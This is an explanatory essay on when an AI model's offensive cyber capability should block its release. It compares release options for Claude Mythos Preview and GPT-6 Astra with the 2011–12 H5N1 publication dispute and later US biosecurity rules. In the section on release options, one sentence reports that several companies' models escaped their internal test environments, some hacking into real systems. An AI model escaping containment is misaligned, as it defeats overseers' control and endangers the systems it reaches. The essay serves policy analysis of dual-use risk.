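# Deciding when offensive cyber capability should block a model release

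## The release decision and the argument for blocking

After training a model, an AI developer has to decide who may use it and for what. For most models this choice is largely commercial. It becomes a security question when the model can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks, as the strongest models of 2026 can. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company reported using the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not plan to make the model generally available.

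### Flaws, attacks and repairs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what it should not. It is like a weak spot in the design of a front-door lock, present in a million locks already sold, that lets someone slide the bolt back without a key. As long as the manufacturer does not know about the flaw, no fix exists, and a software vulnerability in that state is called a zero-day. An exploit is a working program or procedure that uses the flaw, like a burglar's tool that slides the bolt every time. A patch is the manufacturer's fix and, like a replacement part for the lock, protects only the owners who install it.

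Organisations that install a patch late are worse off than before its release, because attackers can learn from the announcement that unpatched systems have a weakness. NCSC New Zealand, the government's cyber security centre, warns that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a newly published vulnerability and its exploitation, which leaves organisations less time to patch. Attackers also often exploit zero-days, vulnerabilities for which no patch yet exists. The British cyber security centre and its foreign partners listed the 15 vulnerabilities that attackers most routinely exploited in 2023, and attackers had first used most of them as zero-days, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities*.

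Knowledge or tools that serve both protection and attack are dual use, and AI models have this property to a high degree. A locksmith who wants to improve a lock looks for weak spots the same way a burglar does, and may even build the burglar's tool to prove to the manufacturer that the problem is real. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at patching. A developer that builds an excellent programming model will probably also get one that is skilled at attacking software.

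After a vulnerability is discovered, though, defenders have more work left than attackers. They have to get a patch written, tested, shipped and installed, while an attacker with an exploit needs only one unpatched machine. When Carlini and colleagues published their findings, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found.

### The range of options

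A developer has more to choose from than release or no release. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access from fully closed to fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Cyber capability calls for a somewhat different ladder from Solaiman's, because use inside the company already carries risk. In the summer of 2026, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, several companies' models turned out to have escaped their internal test environments, in some cases hacking into real systems. From least to most open, the options are these:

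1. No internal use. The developer has a trained model and keeps its own staff from working with it, except to test it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a milder version in November 2026: the company had limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
2. Internal use only. Staff work with the model, for instance to write code, and nobody outside does.
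3. Vetted partners. The developer picks the organisations that get access. Mythos Preview went to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.
4. Public release with some functions blocked, or partial release. The blocking can come from refusals trained into the model or from classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag the dangerous ones. A developer can apply the same blocks to a smaller audience. OpenAI first opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations in a version restricted to defensive uses, as the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).
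5. Full hosted release. Anyone can use everything the model can do, but the model stays on servers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface.
6. Open weights. Anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines.

The developer can reverse any of these release options except the last, making the model downloadable. While the model runs on servers under its control, the developer can close accounts, tighten a classifier or switch the model off, but it can't do this to copies that other people hold. Solaiman adds that misuse of downloadable models is hard to track and that users can more easily disable their safety controls. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for blocking or reversing the release of models that fail safety standards, but a regulator's order to reverse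 a release would not work once other people have copies.

A developer can only partly reverse even a hosted release. If it closes an account, the user keeps any exploit they have already saved. The weights can also leak. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Before Mythos Preview, the best-known case of a developer withholding a language model involved deceptive or abusive text rather than hacking. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce such text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote before he co-founded Anthropic, called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the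 model. OpenAI released a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, an approach it called staged release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* judged in April 2026 that the fear about GPT-2 had been overblown. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, people on Reddit brought up GPT-2 and asked whether this was marketing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. The evidence in the two cases differs, however. OpenAI was predicting that a text generator would be misused, while Anthropic could point to decades-old vulnerabilities that maintainers had since confirmed and fixed.

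### The year 2026 in outline

- 7 April: Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners only.
- June: a government export order enters the picture.
- August: OpenAI pauses GPT-6 Astra, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.
- 3 September: OpenAI starts rolling out Astra, its first model with a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*.
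- 6 October: Anthropic introduces three tiers of access for security professionals.
- 5 November: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.
- 30 November: Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks.

Press reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Johnson described a six-week hold on the release of a model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) both reported a delay in training. Rojas quotes Amodei as saying that the company had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay. The confusion probably arose because Amodei said in the same essay that Anthropic had also paused the general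 release of new frontier models, since its classifiers for catching misuse were not yet good enough. That pause was a release decision, but the six-week delay came before there was a model to release.

### The argument for blocking

The case for withholding a model because of its cyber capability rests on four premises:

1. Release would give attackers something they could not soon get otherwise.
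2. The harm they did with it would exceed what defenders gained.
3. Holding the model back buys time, and people use that time for repair.
4. No lesser measure would do.

If all four premises are true, the developer should keep the model from general release. Anthropic published something close to each premise that day in April 2026, though it did not set out its reasons as a list.

The argument for blocking does not depend on the developer's motives, which outsiders can rarely establish. Understanding AI suggested two commercial reasons for withholding Mythos Preview: Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve so expensive a model widely, and it had an interest in keeping competitors from studying it. The four premises could hold even if both were true. But these possible motives give outsiders good reason to ask for evidence, which is difficult for the developer to provide because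 the best evidence consists of unpatched vulnerabilities. In 2019 the digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI over the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Carlini and colleagues tried to address this sort of complaint by publishing cryptographic hashes of their unpublished findings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets readers check later that the document existed and has not changed. Readers cannot use it to judge the severity of the findings until the document is published.

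Whether release would give attackers anything new depends on what they already have. In April 2026 they could already do a good deal with AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recalls that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets the year before, and that Claude Opus 4.6, on the market since February, could already find unknown vulnerabilities. But Opus 4.6 could hardly build exploits by itself; Carlini and colleagues put its success rate near zero. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers who had no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name this ability to build exploits as one of the primary reasons for the limited release.

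If attackers can get similar capability from another model, blocking a release protects nobody and deprives defenders of the blocked model. A company acting alone would then have little reason to block the release, though an agreement among developers or a law binding them all might still help. GPT-2 came close to this situation, since others replicated it several times within six months.

The word "soon" also limits how long a block the argument can justify. Anthropic expected that it would "not be long" before capabilities like those of Mythos Preview spread. If rivals or criminals catch up in half a year, the premise supports a block of half a year, and it is hard to justify withholding a model permanently on that basis.

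History mostly favours release. Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. They did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect language models to eventually help defenders in the same way, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release carelessly. Release could therefore do more harm than good this year but not in five years, and the balance can also differ between kinds of software. A browser with a large security team may benefit overall, but a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed to hundreds of millions of embedded devices, the small computers built into other products, that are hard to upgrade. Where defenders gain more than attackers, withholding the model makes software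 less safe on balance, and the developer should release it.

Delaying a release does not fix vulnerabilities by itself. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, and that AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within months. This suggests that a block can protect only the most important systems, and that maintainers have to start on those at once. If they do not, or if reports arrive faster than they can write patches, the block only postpones the harm, while everyone else waits for the model's ordinary uses. A head start of months is worth very little for devices that will never get a patch. A developer can also use the time to improve its own safeguards, which Amodei gave as the purpose of the pause on general releases.

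If a lesser measure would be enough, the argument justifies only that smaller restriction. For example, the developer could release the model to the public with its attack functions blocked and give only vetted defenders access to those functions, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic's position in April was that it first had to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Of the four premises, the claim that no lesser measure is enough is the one a developer can most directly make false by its own work, so a block that rests on it should come with some account of which safeguards are missing and when they might be ready. The lesser measures that work on a hosted model mostly don't work with open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and the developer has no accounts to close. A model that is safe enough to host with its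 attack functions blocked may therefore still be too dangerous to release for download.

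## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Nobody can recall a scientific paper once it is published, or a model once people have downloaded it. In late 2011 two teams of virologists wanted to publish work on bird flu that a US advisory board considered too dangerous to print in full. The board recommended publishing the conclusions and withholding the details, but reversed itself four months later.

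The H5N1 influenza virus began devastating bird flocks around the world in 1997. People rarely caught it, but nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections died. It did not spread easily between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel that called for experiments on this question. NIH then funded several projects, including Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams produced H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

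### The advice to withhold the details

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises it on dual-use biology, to review both papers. Eight members received the manuscripts on 12 October with instructions to destroy them afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined them. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction since its creation in 2005.

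Members explained their reasons in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that the details would help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus for harmful purposes. They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication. The public could still be warned that H5N1 was able to adapt to mammals, and governments could still prepare for it, without publication of the methods.

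Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked removing information from papers but came to think the work was too easy to repeat. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the board also worried full publication would draw more laboratories into such research and make an accidental escape more likely.

The board's members agreed less than their public article suggested. In his written statement to the US Senate, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), the board's acting chair said the members were unanimous against publishing the papers in full but split in the vote for redacted versions.

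Fouchier thought the details should be published because *Science* readers in countries with H5N1 outbreaks could then watch for the dangerous changes and stop an outbreak early. He also thought that terrorists had much easier options than repeating his work, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. If he was right about that, withholding the details would have hindered attackers very little. But while he called the work very difficult to put to use, Casadevall and others on the board had concluded that competent people could repeat it.

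The board had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out, and the government passed the board's advice to the authors and journals as a non-binding recommendation. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut details from the papers, Butler reported, on condition that the US government create a system, which did not yet exist, for giving the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. In the meantime the journals held the papers back, and on 20 January leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this kind.

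### The WHO meeting and the reversal

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012, among them Fouchier, Kawaoka and editors from both journals. They read the full and the redacted papers under tight security. The group concluded that redaction was not workable and that full publication was better for public health, but only after a delay to review safety and explain the research to the public. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), the two participants who did not support full publication were Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases.

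The meeting was a poor guide to what disinterested experts thought. Most participants were flu researchers, and the WHO had an interest in openness because it had recently secured a fragile international agreement on sharing virus samples. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that both facts would seem to push the group against restrictions.

The US government then asked the NSABB to review revised versions of the papers. The board met near Washington on 29 and 30 March, read the manuscripts for two hours, and questioned Fouchier for about two more. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

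In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the NSABB favoured unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or unless the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. Under this test, whoever wants to withhold a paper has to make the case. A majority of the board thought the revised papers still raised dual-use concerns but met neither condition.

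Since November, the authors had clarified their results. Many people had believed that the airborne virus killed the ferrets that caught it, but Fauci later told the Senate that it had not. The majority now concluded that neither paper appeared to describe an H5N1 virus that could both cause severe disease and spread through the air between ferrets. The board had also seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, which persuaded the majority that the details might improve surveillance of flu viruses in birds, other animals and people.

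US intelligence officials also gave the board a classified briefing. Keim testified that it gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. When the senators asked what those were, he pointed to fragile international agreements on flu research and control. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), he also admitted that the briefing had greatly affected the votes even though members could not examine the evidence behind it.

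Lastly, officials told the board that selective sharing was impossible. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said so to NPR in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). The members then had to choose between full publication and none. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths*, "The truth is that they found out they couldn't make redaction work". In its official reasons, the majority cited an urgent need for a sharing scheme but did not give the lack of one as a reason to publish.

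A member who preferred redaction in November could have cast one of the 12 votes for publication in March simply because redaction was no longer an option, without thinking the work any safer. Keim and several other members said afterwards that controlled access would still have been their first choice. Keim told the Senate that the majority remained troubled by the research, and he took the split vote as a sign that the board still saw great potential for misuse. The votes therefore show which of two options the board preferred, but they are weaker evidence that it had come to consider the details harmless.

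### What the minority held

The six dissenters accepted publication of Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains. They disagreed with the majority about Fouchier's data. They thought his modified viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be as pathogenic as the natural strain, so the paper would enable misuse "immediately and directly". David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, told Nature that he had seen no data suggesting that the modified viruses were less virulent.

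Both sides had the same manuscript and had questioned the same author. In oral evidence to the Senate committee, Keim said that the experiments used few ferrets and that some of the data were less than definitive, which may explain why the two sides still disagreed about so basic a fact. He said elsewhere that even the 12 who voted for publication were uneasy about this uncertainty.

The minority also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might not evolve along the path found in the laboratory, and watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. Existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus in time to stop it from spreading. They accepted that the details might have some value but thought the full benefit was unlikely to come soon.

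Osterholm, a public health researcher and one of the six, later attacked the process in a letter that leaked. He wrote that officials had designed the agenda to produce the result, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). The experts who spoke about how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. Nobody from frontline surveillance appeared to test the claim that the details would help. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it left out the danger that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

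NIH's Amy Patterson rejected the charge. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda in advance and sent no comments, that a US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. Her answers weaken the suggestion that NIH had planned the outcome, but Keim conceded part of Osterholm's case. He told the senators that the witness list was biased because the main speakers wanted their work published, though he thought experienced scientists could allow for the bias. They could not do the same with a secret briefing, and he called the board "a little bit naive" on that subject.

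The arrangement also created a conflict of interest. NIH had paid for the two studies, managed the board, and funded the research of some board members. Imperiale admitted to Nature that the thought of upsetting his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience in favouring publication. Fauci called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous".

### Why the need-to-know scheme failed

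Under the December 2011 plan, scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would have received the details that the public version left out. The idea resembles trusted access to AI models. To carry out the plan, the government would have had to decide who qualified, who would judge the applications, how to send the material securely, and how to keep recipients from passing it on. The WHO group discussed these questions in February but could not answer them in the time available.

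Legal obstacles were part of the reason. Export controls restrict sending technology with military uses across borders, and they can cover information as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while scientists share it openly. When Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit distribution, they lost the exemption, and US and Dutch controls began to apply. This made it harder to send the details even to people who needed them. GBH reported that the NSABB itself needed special export licences before foreign experts at its March meeting could read the papers, and that the experts had to hand back their copies.

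NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries were another obstacle to setting up a scheme quickly. Someone in one of those countries might have obtained the details by requesting them from a public body. An American scheme also posed a political problem, because countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could see it as withholding information from the places most at risk. According to Berns, no agency was willing to take on the scheme.

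Even a well-run scheme might not have kept the details secret. The WHO group noted that the researchers had used familiar techniques, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

A government could remove some of these obstacles before the next dangerous paper arrives by settling the legal questions and appointing an agency. The NSABB urged the US government to do this in the same report that recommended publication. But preparation would not help with a secret that experts can reconstruct or have already read. Lack of time was decisive for the H5N1 papers, since officials had only a few months and the WHO group considered the public health need urgent. More time might still not have been enough.

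### The Dutch export licence

The US government accepted the board's recommendations in April, but Fouchier still could not publish. Many Dutch officials had wanted to stop his paper but had no law made for the purpose, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to the European Union's export rules. On 7 March the Dutch health minister had told parliament that Fouchier needed a permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the EU. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that he had needed one even for the meeting in Geneva.

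Fouchier argued that his work was basic research and therefore exempt from the licence requirement. He at first vowed to submit the paper without a licence, which could have brought him up to six years in prison, but then applied for one under protest. Dutch officials had to act before the paper reached *Science* because, as Fouchier explained, the US constitution would protect the American journal's right to publish once it had the paper.

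Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted the licence on 27 April, four weeks after the NSABB's vote. He said he had weighed research freedom, health and safety, and had taken the American decision into account, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

Erasmus Medical Center went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to require a licence, as Pandemic Information News' *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies* (2013) reported. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, but only because Erasmus had received its licence and so had nothing left to sue over. That left unsettled whether the work was basic research and whether a government may use export law in this way. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist,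 told Arms Control Law that scientists and their lawyers generally assumed that they still had to apply for a licence.

### A review after the work was done

People on every side complained that the review had come too late. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss such matters "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By October 2011 the teams had made the viruses, written the papers and, in Fouchier's case, told a conference about the result. The board could only recommend what to do with information that many people had already seen, because it was too late to recommend a safer experiment or advise against doing one. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Ebright, who thought that NIH should never have funded the research, expected the unpublished parts to leak online anyway.

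Officials had earlier chances to address the risk of misuse. The NIH panel of 2006 paid close attention to laboratory safety, but the virologist Robert Webster, a panel member, recalled that misuse "didn't really surface" as a concern. In 2007 the NSABB recommended that researchers and institutions report potential risks at the earliest stage of a project. The government mostly did not act on this advice because scientists resisted more paperwork. Fouchier had served on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Under the code, scientists were asked to think about misuse, but he could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable. On the day the NSABB met in March 2012, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund.

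Van der Bruggen pointed out that earlier review is limited because researchers do not know their results in advance, and Fouchier's team was surprised by its own. A committee in 2006 could have seen that the goal was a virus that spread between mammals, but not how few changes that would take or whether the virus would remain deadly. The board divided over those facts in 2012. An early review would have given officials more options, but they would still have needed a second review when the results came in.

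### What hindsight can settle

The dispute delayed the papers only briefly. The journals had planned to publish in mid-March, according to the editor of *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about seven weeks late, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about three months late. Any benefit from the delay had to come from what people did in that time, such as reviewing laboratory safety.

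The claim of immediate benefit looks weak on the evidence of 2012. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that the information had "direct applicability to ongoing and future influenza surveillance efforts". A week later Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs why he doubted this. He said that surveillance systems rarely collected genetic data and analysed very few sequences in real time. If they did find a dangerous change in a flock, countries would kill the infected birds, as they already did. At the same hearing, Fauci granted that surveillance was limited but defended the research, arguing that knowledge accumulates and becomes useful later. That may well be true, but it gives much less reason to hurry than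 Collins's claim does.

No attack or outbreak since publication is publicly known to have used the papers, but that doesn't prove the majority was right about the danger either. The dissenters feared an unlikely event with enormous consequences, and even if they estimated the risk correctly, a decade would usually pass without such an event. Officials predicted that redaction would damage international cooperation on flu. That prediction is just as hard to check, because the journals never published redacted versions.

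The prediction that has held up best is Osterholm's complaint that the board had "kicked the can down the road". Fouchier told the March meeting about a further result that he had left out of the paper, and even the majority wanted information of that kind kept out of print. Another dispute was already foreseeable, and the board had no better way to handle it. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge and one of the six dissenters, found in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. Three years later, the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) was still intended to lay the groundwork for a government policy on how to share such findings.

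## Other dangerous findings and the rules they produced

The NSABB already had written criteria when it took up the bird flu papers, including some it had drawn up itself. Scientists and officials had been trying since the anthrax letters of 2001 to decide which biological findings are too dangerous to publish. They agreed fairly quickly on the kinds of research that need closer review, but have never settled what should happen after that review. US policy on this question changed again in July 2026.

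### What the criteria say

In January 2003, journal editors, scientists and government officials met in Washington and drafted the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003). Its 32 signatories included the editors of *Science* and *Nature*. They agreed that some information is too useful to terrorists to publish, but admitted they could not yet capture it "with lists or definitions". They left the judgement to editors. If an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. The signatories also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, which is often the same detail an attacker would want.

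One of the signatories, the geneticist Gerald Fink, chaired a committee that did write a list. The Fink report, published in 2004 as the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven classes of "experiments of concern". These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous;
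4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which species it infects;
6. help it escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make a biological agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

Fink's committee wanted such experiments to be reviewed before they began, but did not propose banning any class of them outright. A local biosafety committee would review proposals first and pass the difficult ones to a national committee, and the director of NIH might make the final decision. Fink's committee preferred early review because researchers have often told colleagues about their results by the time they submit a paper, as Fouchier later did in Malta.

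The committee relied on scientists and journals to govern publication themselves. It opposed any new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It thought vague categories would scare researchers away from biodefence, and that losing them was a greater danger than the occasional harmful paper. It also proposed the advisory board that became the NSABB.

In 2007 the NSABB defined "dual-use research of concern" as research that can be reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" matters most, because almost any finding about a pathogen could help an attacker after enough further work. The board also listed seven categories of research that deserved especially careful assessment. They overlapped heavily with Fink's, but the board dropped weapon-making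 as a separate category and added two: making a population more susceptible to an agent, and creating a new agent or bringing back an extinct one.

The board also said that authors and journals could change a worrying paper's content, timing or audience, for instance by adding context, removing details, delaying publication, or sending the full version only to people who needed it. In 2011 the board recommended restricted sharing for the bird flu papers, an option it had described four years earlier, but nobody had built a system for it in the meantime.

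### Four hard cases

The NSABB reviewed its first case in 2005, within months of its first meeting. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and *Science* was about to publish their paper. Federal health officials asked the board for an urgent review. Members judged that understanding why the virus had been so deadly would help scientists prepare for another pandemic. They voted unanimously for publication, asking only for added text on safety and public health, and the journal withheld nothing. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, later wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

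A few months earlier, the government had tried to stop a paper without involving the board. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford had built a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin and used it to compare ways of preventing one. Shortly before the National Academy of Sciences was due to publish the paper in its journal, *PNAS*, an official at the Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to, calling the paper a road map for terrorists. The academy delayed publication for about a month, met government officials, and then published the paper in full. The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, argued that an attacker could already find the dangerous information online and that the analysis would help people protect the milk supply.

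In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a sample from a sick infant. They believed that existing antitoxins would not work against it. After consulting federal agencies, they agreed with the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the finding but withhold the toxin's genetic sequence until there was a treatment. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it, and the sequence was public by 2015. The condition for ending the secrecy was a good one because a laboratory could test whether a treatment worked. But other scientists could not check the alarming claim from the paper alone, so withholding the sequence may have prolonged a false alarm.

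US oversight mostly did not cover the horsepox research. A team under David Evans at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. A US drug company that wanted to develop a smallpox vaccine paid for the work. *PLOS ONE* published the paper, including its methods, in January 2018, after the journal's dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics such as the biosecurity researcher Gregory Koblentz thought the benefits were small, because smallpox vaccines already existed, and feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox itself. US oversight at the time depended on federal funding and a short list of agents, and this was a privately funded Canadian project on an unlisted virus.

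The NSABB's seven categories would have been a poor way to predict these four decisions. The 1918 virus and horsepox papers clearly fit the category of bringing back an extinct agent, yet journals published both with their methods. Somebody wanted to hold back the other two papers, but neither fits a list of ways to make an agent worse, because the milk paper was mathematics and the California team had discovered a natural toxin, not altered one. The board's general definition arguably covers all four papers, so it does not help an editor choose among them.

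Editors and officials instead asked whether attackers could already get the information, whether a treatment existed at the time, and whether the work would help prepare for an outbreak. These are better questions than whether a paper belongs to a category, but the answers can go out of date, as the answer about the antitoxin did.

### From review to prohibition

After the bird flu dispute, the US government turned the categories into conditions for research funding. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins, and a 2014 policy extended the duty to universities and other institutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* noted that Congress could also require federal review of worrying papers before publication, but Congress never did. From October 2014 to December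 2017, the government also paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed the funding with an extra layer of review.

In May 2024 the White House merged these rules into one policy with two levels of oversight, the stricter one for work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, a day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Agencies suspended 40 projects that year, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

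The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes in nearly the words the NSABB used in 2007, when the board meant them as signs that research needed a closer look. Under the new policy, the government may not fund an experiment that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". One of the seven is reconstituting an extinct agent, and Huxiu gives the 1918 virus as an example. The government can therefore no longer fund the kind of work whose publication the board unanimously supported in 2005.

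Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding after review. The researcher and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the project from becoming forbidden research. A single independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. This partly addresses the complaints about NIH's conflict of interest in 2012. The body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

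The rules also cover unexpected results. A researcher whose project may have crossed the rules' threshold has to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report the problem can lose their grant and access to federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

With penalties like that, researchers need to know which research is prohibited, and the policy leaves this unclear. Its main table prohibits funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but a footnote says that benefits for medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm. According to an article on Huxiu, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.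 CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology also objected. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather have the government invest in safe facilities and training.

The vagueness comes partly from fixing an older problem. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the government replaced a limited list of pathogens with an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to follow, but it can omit a virus such as horsepox. Judging research by its consequences closes that gap, but competent scientists can disagree about the same experiment, much as the NSABB's members did over Fouchier's ferret experiments.

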